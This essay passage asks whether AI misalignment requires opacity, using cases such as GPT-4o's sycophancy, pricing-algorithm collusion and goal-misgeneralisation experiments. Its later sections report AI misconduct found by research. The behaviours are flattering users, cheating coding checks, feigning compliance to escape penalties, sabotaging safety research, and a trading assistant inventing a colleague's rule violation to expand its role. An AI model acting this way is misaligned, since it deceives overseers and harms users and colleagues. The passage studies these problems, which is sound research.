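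OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate the model's responses in training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

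OpenAI therefore knew the components of its target and had chosen their weights. It had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. But it did not know how the new mixture had changed the model. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the results of the tests it did run generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

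The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This is the case in which opacity of mechanism most plausibly played a causal role. If the testers could have read a growing tendency to agree with users from the model's weights, they would have had stronger evidence than a feeling to weigh against the good test results. But a behavioural test for sycophancy would probably have worked as well, and OpenAI decided to add one. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. These measures change the target and the tests,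 and none requires understanding how the network works internally.

The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the fault because it counted thumbs-up, thumbs-down and other signs of whether people liked the model, and the update had just trained the model to earn that kind of approval. Actuaries have the same problem when they check a cost model against costs, as do engineers when they judge an engagement ranking by time spent on the platform. A test that uses the proxy cannot show how the proxy differs from what people want. The hospital's medical records and Milli and colleagues' survey could show the difference because they measured something other than the proxy.

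### How far these cases can be trusted

Researchers and journalists write about systems like these because something went wrong, and they seldom write about proxies that work well. These cases therefore cannot show how often known proxies do harm, or whether they do so more or less often than hidden goals. A single clear case would still refute the claim that misaligned optimisation requires opacity.

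The engagement case is the least clear, because the company got the engagement it wanted. The ranking is misaligned only if the wishes of users and the public also count, and users' wishes were mixed, since they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's intention is clear, but the network was opaque, and OpenAI's own account is the main evidence of what happened inside it.

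The health-care case holds up best, although someone could defend its target too. The care programmes existed partly to save money, so Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice. They add that the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises that lead to expensive emergency treatment, not by reducing spending across the board. Even a hospital that cared only about money therefore had good reason to predict avoidable costs instead, which would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. The manufacturer also started work on a new target once it saw the results, which suggests that the old one did not do what the manufacturer wanted.

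### Opaque to the public but not to the developer

A defender of the claim that opacity is necessary can reply that all three systems were opaque to the people they affected. Patients could not see that the score was a forecast of their bills, and before 2023 Twitter users could not see the formula behind their feeds. If "opaque" means opaque to outsiders, all three cases are consistent with the claim.

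This kind of opacity did matter in the health-care case, because secrecy can help misalignment go unnoticed. Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms from the outside, where they can document a disparity but only guess at its cause. In this case they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, as well as data on the patients' later health, and within one study they found the cause and a promising repair. The bias would probably not have lasted as long if outsiders had been given such access earlier.

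Secrecy does not explain how the misalignment arose. The manufacturer chose cost as its target and Twitter chose its weights, and both knew what they were optimising for. Secrecy also does not distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones, because companies keep most of their commercial software private, harmful or not. In the gridworlds nothing was hidden, but the best-scoring behaviour was still wrong.

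X comes closest to a real test of whether openness to the public ends the problem, and so far openness has not ended it. The test is weak because X was only partly open. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in the 2025 code where the running system depends on something X did not release. The code set all 30 ranking weights to zero by default, and the working values were held elsewhere. X had also begun to use its own language model, Grok, to label posts as spam or low quality, and the code does not show how Grok assigns these labels. One could therefore fairly argue that nobody has yet tried full disclosure.

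Even so, redefining opacity this way changes the remedy. Bekavac and Mayer ask for the working values of the weights, the instructions given to Grok, and records of which code actually runs. X could supply most of this by disclosing it, without any advance in interpretability. European law already lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms, and researchers' access to data was one of the three grounds on which the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. Disclosure may not change how X ranks posts, though. Anyone can now read that it adds up predicted reactions, and the company has little commercial reason to rank posts by anything else while its rivals compete for the same users' time.

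## Models and experiments on competition between transparent systems

Competition like that between X and its rivals is the hardest test of the claim that misaligned optimisation needs opacity. In the health-care and ChatGPT cases, the developers knew what they were optimising for but did not foresee the results. A model of competition can also remove that ignorance by assuming that every firm fully understands every system and its effects.

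### Two firms that know everything

Suppose two firms run rival video apps, and each must choose between two ranking programs. The restrained program shows people what they say they want to see. The harmful one keeps them watching late into the night, so they lose sleep. Anyone can read both programs, and years of research have established what each one does.

The market is worth 20 a year. Firms that use the same program split it equally, but a firm that uses the harmful program against a restrained rival takes 14 and leaves 6. The harmful program costs its owner 1 in handling complaints and costs the public 8.

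| | Firm B restrained | Firm B harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrained | A 10, B 10, public 0 | A 6, B 13, public −8 |
| Firm A harmful | A 13, B 6, public −8 | A 9, B 9, public −16 |

If B uses the restrained program, A earns 13 from the harmful program and 10 from the restrained one. If B uses the harmful program, A earns 9 from the harmful program and 6 from the restrained one. Either way, A earns 3 more by doing harm, and so does B. Both therefore deploy the harmful program and earn 9 each, although they would earn 10 each if both were restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

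This result does not depend on opacity. The directors can read the code, know about the lost sleep and can predict what their rival will do, so they would learn nothing new from an interpretability tool. A fine of 4 for using the harmful program would change both decisions.

The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that the firms choose once and cannot make a binding agreement. Firms that face this choice every year might each stay restrained for as long as the other does. A firm that broke such an arrangement would gain 3 in the first year and lose 1 in every later year, so restraint is the better choice if the firms care enough about the future. Each firm must also be able to see which program the other is running, so legibility can help sustain restraint in this case.

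### A race in which information adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

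A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. The number $e$ measures enmity. When it equals 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity $e$ | Importance of skill $\mu$ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
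|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

To see why information can hurt, suppose that all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below $s-\Delta$, and winning that way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

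$$s(1-e)\ge s-\Delta,\quad\text{which means}\quad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With $e=1$ and a lead of 0.2, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front. Everyone then knows that the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell when a rival is close behind, so they do not make these drastic cuts.

Teams that know everyone's capability are sometimes safer than teams that know only their own, as in the last row of the table. But in this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either level of knowledge. Adding teams increases the danger in most circumstances. With $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster under complete ignorance from 0 to 60%.

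The information in this model concerns rivals' capabilities, which interpretability research would not reveal. The model is relevant to the opacity claim because the teams know the odds of disaster exactly and still race. But it does not specify what makes the AI dangerous. The AI may go wrong because nobody can read it, and interpretability work may be one of the precautions the teams skip. The result also depends on precautions taking time. If a tool made AI safe without slowing anybody down, every team would use it and the race would do no harm. So the model counts against the idea that people who understand a danger will avoid it, but opacity could still be part of the danger.

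### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Many online shops already leave their prices to software. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple pricing programs into a simulated market to see whether they would compete. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. In the main experiments there were two firms and 15 possible prices. Each row of a program's table stood for the last pair of prices, and each column for a price it could charge next. That makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. After every period, the program updated the cell it had just used:

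$$Q\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q+\alpha\left(\pi+\delta\max Q'\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $\max Q'$ is the highest estimate in the row that comes next, $\alpha$ sets how fast new results replace old ones, and $\delta=0.95$ is the weight on future profit. The programs started with random prices and experimented less and less. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

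The programs still learned to charge high prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is a monopoly's, they averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning and experimentation settings. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again. The same kind of threat could restrain the two video firms, but here it works against customers. As a check, Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profit, which makes later punishment matter less. At a weight of 0.35, profit on this scale fell to 16%, of which up to 12 percentage points could come from price rounding.

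Anyone can look up in the finished table what the program will charge after any pair of prices. The program's goal, to maximise its owner's profit, is also plain. But the interaction was too complex to solve mathematically, so Calvano and colleagues ran simulations to find out its consequences. Only firms that know of the results can foresee the outcome.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to real shops. At a middle setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would take about 19 months if they set one price a minute. Prices started to rise much earlier, though.

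Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that a simple rule can raise prices without learning or threats when firms react to each other at different speeds. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

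An invented market illustrates the rule. Two firms have no costs, and each sells 42 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. The faster firm runs a one-line program that sets the most profitable response to its rival's price, which is a quarter of the sum of 42 and that price.

| | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
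| Both choose at the same time | 14 | 14 | 392 | 392 |
| The fast firm's program responds | 15 | 14.25 | 393.75 | 406.13 |
| A cartel | 21 | 21 | 441 | 441 |

When both firms set prices at the same time, the slow firm earns less if it charges more than 14. When it knows that the faster firm's program will raise its own price by a quarter of any increase, the slow firm loses fewer customers by charging more, and its best price becomes 15. Both firms then charge and earn more, though the faster firm charges less than the slow one. Brown and MacKay also show that if both firms use rules that respond to the other's price, even simple linear rules can support the cartel price.

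They assume that firms have complete information, so every firm can foresee the result. Fitting their model to the five retailers, they estimate that, compared with simultaneous pricing, these pricing methods raise prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lower the benefit to consumers by 4%. The estimate depends on their model of demand, and part of the difference between the retailers' prices could have other causes, such as different kinds of customer. But the mechanism does not depend on anyone being mistaken about a program or its effects.

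Readable rules can also produce results that their users don't expect. Brown and MacKay recount how one Amazon seller priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised the price by about 27%, and it reached nearly $24 million. A $100 book would reach that price in just over 50 rounds. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but nobody seems to have done so.

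### Training language models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for a similar effect in systems that write persuasive text rather than choose a single price. They trained two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

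For each item, a model wrote two versions of a text. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the versions and chose between them. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the first model on the version most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per market, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or harmful content.

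The following results are for text feedback. A share of 50% would mean that training had made the model no more persuasive.

| Market | Model | Comparisons won after training | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
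| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the elections market and for encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Across both models and all five problems, the rate rose in nine of ten cases and fell in one, Llama's disinformation on social media.

The biggest increase was in Qwen's false posts, which rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, a rise El and Zou report as 188.6%. The increase in Llama's misrepresentations in sales pitches is much less convincing, since it is about four pitches, from 23 to 27, and GPT-4o's count for the untrained model varied between 18 and 26 when El and Zou repeated the check. Qwen's sales results are also puzzling, because training hardly helped it win customers but its misrepresentations still rose, from about 9 pitches to between 13 and 15. False claims can therefore become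 more common in training without bringing much competitive advantage.

El and Zou tested the sales results on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This supports the simulated gain in persuasiveness but doesn't test whether people reward false claims. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by demographics such as age and income instead of by biography, the competitive gains remained. Misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

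In this experiment, each model competed against its own drafts in training and against its earlier version in the tests. Because no rival firms adapted to each other, the experiment isolates the effect of rewarding whatever wins.

The models are also opaque neural networks, so the experiment cannot show what transparent competitors would do. However, people could see the false claims without knowing anything about the networks. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A company could catch such errors by comparing each pitch with the facts. Whether it would do so depends partly on how many sales the errors bring in.

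### Selection and the limits of penalties

Competitive selection can spread a harmful trait even when everyone can see how the trait works. Suppose that an advertising agency has a library of readable templates, 2% of which contain a false claim. In each round, its program repeatedly picks two templates at random, tries both on customers, and copies the more successful one into the next library. If a template with a false claim beats an honest one 60% of the time, a share $q$ of false templates becomes

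$$q'=q^2+2q(1-q)\times0.6.$$

The share rises from 2% to 2.4% after one round, 11% after ten and 46% after twenty. The agency could delete the false templates at any time, but it would lose some customers to agencies that kept theirs.

Dan Hendrycks's 2023 work on selection in AI examines how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources, according to the summary in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). Developers copy successful models, training introduces variation, and models compete for computing power and money, so selection can occur even if no system wants to reproduce.

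Selection can also favour good behaviour. In Lo and Zhao's model, an aligned AI system spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on its own growth. People then reward systems that they believe have helped, with resources worth a fraction $B$ of the normal yield. If they reward an aligned system with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, selection favours full alignment whenever

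$$(2s-1)B\ge c.$$

If a system loses 10% by helping and gains 20% when rewarded, alignment spreads only if people reward the right systems at least 75% of the time. If they reward systems at random, it never spreads. Legibility matters a great deal in this model because people have to be able to tell which systems deserve the reward.

But somebody also has to pay for checking and rewarding the systems. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who leave this to others do better. In the model, the people who pay gradually disappear, and alignment disappears with them, even though nobody has misunderstood anything.

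Punishment creates a different problem, which Lo and Zhao model with four types of AI system. A self-directed system ignores people's wishes. A compliant system loses 10% of its growth by helping, an imitator loses 15% by making itself look compliant, and an evader loses 20% by spreading outside human control. People cut the growth of every system they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge self-directed and compliant systems 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be without these losses and cuts.

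| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Imitator | Evader | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Imitator |

Self-directed systems stay ahead when the penalty is weak. A very strong penalty harms wrongly punished compliant systems so much that imitating compliance works better than complying. With these numbers, real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

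The upper limit comes entirely from mistakes in evaluation. If people always judged compliant systems correctly, those systems would grow at 0.9 whatever the penalty, and neither imitators nor evaders could match them. Even the harshest penalty favours real compliance once the error rate falls below about 5.6%. The finding that strong penalties backfire is therefore evidence that legibility matters, because imitators can prosper only where people cannot recognise them. These numbers are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao do not measure how real AI systems respond to penalties.

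### When transparency helps competitors to cooperate

Legibility could also let the two video firms escape their dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose each video firm submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, deploy the restrained system. Otherwise, deploy the harmful one." The programs match, so both firms deploy the restrained system and earn 10. If one firm submits anything else, the other deploys the harmful system, and the firm that switched earns at most 9. Neither firm gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium. It produces mutual restraint in a single round, which the original game could not.

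It works only if each firm can read the program that its rival will really run and neither can replace its program after the check. This version also requires the two programs to have identical text, so a stray comment in one would trigger deployment of the harmful system. Cooperation is only one possible result, because if both firms submit a program that always deploys the harmful system, neither can gain by changing its program alone.

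Even successful cooperation may not help the public. Calvano and colleagues mention a 2015 argument by Salcedo that optimised pricing programs will inevitably collude if each can periodically "decode" the others. They consider its practical relevance controversial because it assumes that the other programs stay unchanged in the meantime. But the logic is the same as for the video firms. In the small pricing market, two programs that could read each other might settle on 21 instead of 14. Being able to read each other helps competitors avoid outcomes that are bad for them, but the public benefits only when its interests coincide with theirs.

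Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, describe conditions under which competition itself protects users. In their example, a doctor consults AI models whose makers have financial ties to drug companies. Every model values good treatment but adds a bonus for its own company's drug. With invented scores and a bonus of 3, this might give:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
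|---|---|---|---|
| True value to the patient | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Company A's model | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Company B's model | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Company C's model | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of the three models | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Each model is biased towards its own company's drug, but averaging the models adds exactly 1 to every drug, so the average ranks the drugs in their true order. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted combination of the models' goals comes close to the user's goal, apart from a constant. They call this the convex hull condition, and it becomes easier to meet as more varied models enter the market.

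In one version of the theory, the doctor evaluates all the models and uses whichever serves her best, so she does not have to calculate the average herself. Suppose she relies on company A's model, which recommends drug A. Company B can win her over by offering an honest model, which would lead her to choose drug B. Company B has a reason to do this because it scores drug B at 9 and drug A at 5. In general, if her interests are a weighted average of the companies' interests, any change that helps her must also help at least one company, and that company has a reason to offer it. In equilibrium, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

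The condition fails when all the companies share a bias. Suppose the best treatment is no drug, with a true value of 6.5. No company adds a bonus for that option, so its average stays at 6.5 and drug B wins with 7. Competition among drug companies would not correct their shared preference for selling drugs, just as competition among social media platforms may not correct their shared interest in people's time. The guarantee also covers only the user who chooses the model, not other people affected by her choice.

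Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on film ratings, ethical judgements and opinion polls. For the ethical judgements, a language model scored 1,000 scenarios, first using one set of instructions that stood in for a person's values, and then using 100 rephrased versions of it. The best weighted combination of scores from the rephrased versions was substantially closer to the original scores than those from any single version, and the other tests gave similar results. These experiments support the condition but did not test it in a real market. In separate small simulations of competing providers, users did at least as well as the theory predicted.

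This requires some legibility, because users must know how each model will behave or be able to measure how well it serves them. They do not need to understand the models' weights. A doctor might learn enough by tracking her patients' recoveries under each model.

### Whether the AI or its owner is misaligned

The broad definition of misaligned optimisation includes many of these systems because their targets depart from what the people affected want. Someone who counts only the owner's wishes could object that a pricing program is aligned if it raises its owner's profit, and that any harm to customers is the fault of the owner or the market.

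| Case | Does the system do what its owner wants? | What remains hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Rival video apps | Yes, given what the rival does | Nothing |
| Race to build AI | Not if it causes a disaster | Possibly what makes the AI dangerous |
| Learned price collusion | Yes, it raises profit | The outcome, until somebody runs the experiment |
| Rules that follow a rival's price | Yes | Nothing |
| *Moloch's Bargain* | Partly, since it wins approval but ignores the instruction to be truthful | How the network works |
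| Imitated compliance | No | The system's real behaviour |

The systems serve their owners faithfully in the two cases where nothing is hidden, and something is or may be hidden whenever a system departs from its owner's wishes. These studies therefore show that misalignment does not require opacity on the broad definition of misalignment, but they do not show this on the narrow one.

With a small change, the video app example also satisfies the narrow definition. Suppose the cost of 1 comes from the harmful program sometimes ignoring its owner's instructions, in ways everyone can predict, instead of from handling complaints. The payoffs stay the same, so both firms still deploy a program they know will disobey them. None of the studies tests a case like this, although Carlsmith expects some developers to behave this way. But the owners would gain 1 by removing the disobedience, so the example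 also assumes that a fault people can read may still be too expensive to repair.

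## Experiments on neural networks that learned a goal nobody chose

In most cases so far, somebody had written the harmful target down. The opacity claim looks much stronger when developers reward exactly the right thing and the network still learns to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Its agents kept their skills in a new situation but used them to pursue the wrong goal. No line of code contains such a goal, so nobody can find it by reading the program.

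### How a correct reward leaves the goal open

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward, so the reward is correct if the goal is an agent that collects coins.

In every level of the standard game, an agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right and ignores the coin can press the same buttons and earn the same reward. Training changes the weights only in response to an agent's actions and rewards, so the reward cannot favour one agent over the other. A person watching them play could not tell them apart either.

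An invented learner with just two weights shows how training settles the matter anyway. It computes

$$y = w_1 c + w_2 r$$

and moves right if $y$ is positive and left if it is negative. The input $c$ is 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The input $r$ marks the direction in which the level runs. It is always 2, because this feature is easier to pick out from the picture. In training, the coin is always on the right and the correct output is 1.

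Both weights start at 0, the error is $(y-1)^2$ and the step size is 0.1. The slope of the error is −2 for $w_1$ and −4 for $w_2$, so the first step sets the weights to 0.2 and 0.4. The output is now $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$, so the error is zero and training stops changing the weights. But if the coin is on the left, the output is $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$, and the learner walks away from the coin.

Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ fits the training levels perfectly. The pair (1, 0) follows the coin, and (0, 0.5) ignores it. Training arrived at a mixture in which direction outweighs the coin, because the stronger signal produced the larger step. Researchers call such tendencies of a model and its training method inductive biases. If the developer adds even one level with the coin on the left, where the correct output is −1, (1, 0) becomes the only pair that fits every level.

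Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to make the agent competent, and some other goal must correlate with the reward during training but not later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, but meeting both does not guarantee the failure. The outcome then depends on inductive biases, and a substitute goal may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or yields reward more often.

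### Moving the coin

In the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The networks still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Unlike the boat in the gridworld race, they scored badly on the reward used to train them, so a flaw in the reward cannot explain the result.

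A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, and when it missed the coin, it kept moving right. The path to the right often runs through the coin, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. An agent that always headed right would lose little reward in such training. If it got 59% of the randomly placed coins, it would miss a coin in only about 0.8% of all levels, yet a difference of roughly this size was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and reported another simple fix. Agents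 trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

The unintended goal was harder to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then varied the cheese's position during training, within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

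In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is misaligned depends on whether the developer wanted yellow things or lines. The developer did not have to decide this during training, so the goal is as ambiguous as that of the contractor's printed route table.

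Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by asking whether pursuit of some goal explains an agent's behaviour better than a fixed routine does. They tried this on a small grid where they could calculate the probabilities. They found a 0.9999 probability that an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

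Even examining the internals of the CoinRun agents could mislead somebody about their goal. Each agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there, so somebody who studied the critic might wrongly conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept going through it in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it.

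### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent has 3.5 million weights, and during training the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five squares. They ran it in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so going to the corner was only part of what it had learned. Three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network seems to have several goals, and which one it follows depends partly on how near the cheese is.

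About halfway through the network, the numbers it computes form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. In 11 of these, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the agent's moves, the researchers replaced their values with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

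The researchers could also steer the agent. They changed one of the 32,768 numbers at one point in the network, setting a single number in one channel to a high value. This often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, but not for every location. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network, which they did not find, also direct the agent towards the cheese.

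The 11 channels might only record where the cheese is, while later layers determine what the agent does. A follow-up project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer and found many channels that correspond to moving up, right, down or left. These directions led to the cheese when it was in its usual region, but often led to the top right corner when it was elsewhere. This is closer to a readable account of the fault, but the researchers already knew about the fault from watching the agent. They did not test whether somebody who had seen only the channels could have predicted it.

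### Language models that learned more than the task

The agents in these experiments had encountered only games. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that many examples of goal misgeneralisation involve very simple systems and that none comes close to catastrophe. He expects the range of such errors to narrow as systems encounter more situations. When he asked GPT-4o about a game from Langosco and colleagues in which an agent hoarded keys instead of opening chests, it explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

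Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned the same model, GPT-4o, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it told a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman, and it asserted that AI should enslave humans.

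On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original GPT-4o never did. GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. They filtered out incoherent answers, and a separate copy of GPT-4o judged the rest.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind it made the difference. On that view, the model learned from the examples both to write insecure code and to be an assistant that harms its users.

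In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution. They found no strong run that fit the training data as well as the original and behaved better elsewhere. So even if a narrow solution fits equally well, ordinary training may seldom produce it.

This evidence differs slightly from the CoinRun evidence because the developers here deliberately trained on bad examples, so they did not supply a correct reward. Betley and colleagues also distinguish the effect from goal misgeneralisation, because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and serves no single goal. A model that offers dangerous advice in one answer and praises Nazis in another may not be optimising for anything. The experiment still shows that the developers of a capable model can get behaviour they neither chose nor expected.

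### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Anthropic reported a version in 2025 that needs no deliberately bad examples. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose automatic checks the models could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved on unrelated tests, where they reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute without access to Claude's weights or the details of Anthropic's training. They used four open models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. As a control, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

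In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings. In another version, the models' only information about the loopholes came from invented documents that the researchers had added to earlier training. Both Olmo models learned to use the loopholes, but the GPT-OSS models did not.

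The researchers scored misbehaviour on six tests. In the most revealing test, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role if it invents a rule violation by a human colleague.

| Model and source of the loopholes | Average over six tests | Framed the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
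| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 4% |

The average depends heavily on this one test. The worst run in the table averages only about 2.4% on the other five. The Olmo 7B control also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes that model's increase less certain. When a further version combined the documents with the instructions, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating occurred consistently in their experiments but spread inconsistently.

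*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a clearer result from training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Their misalignment scores rose along with the cheating and ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat showed no such rise, and training in a patched version of the environment kept misalignment low.

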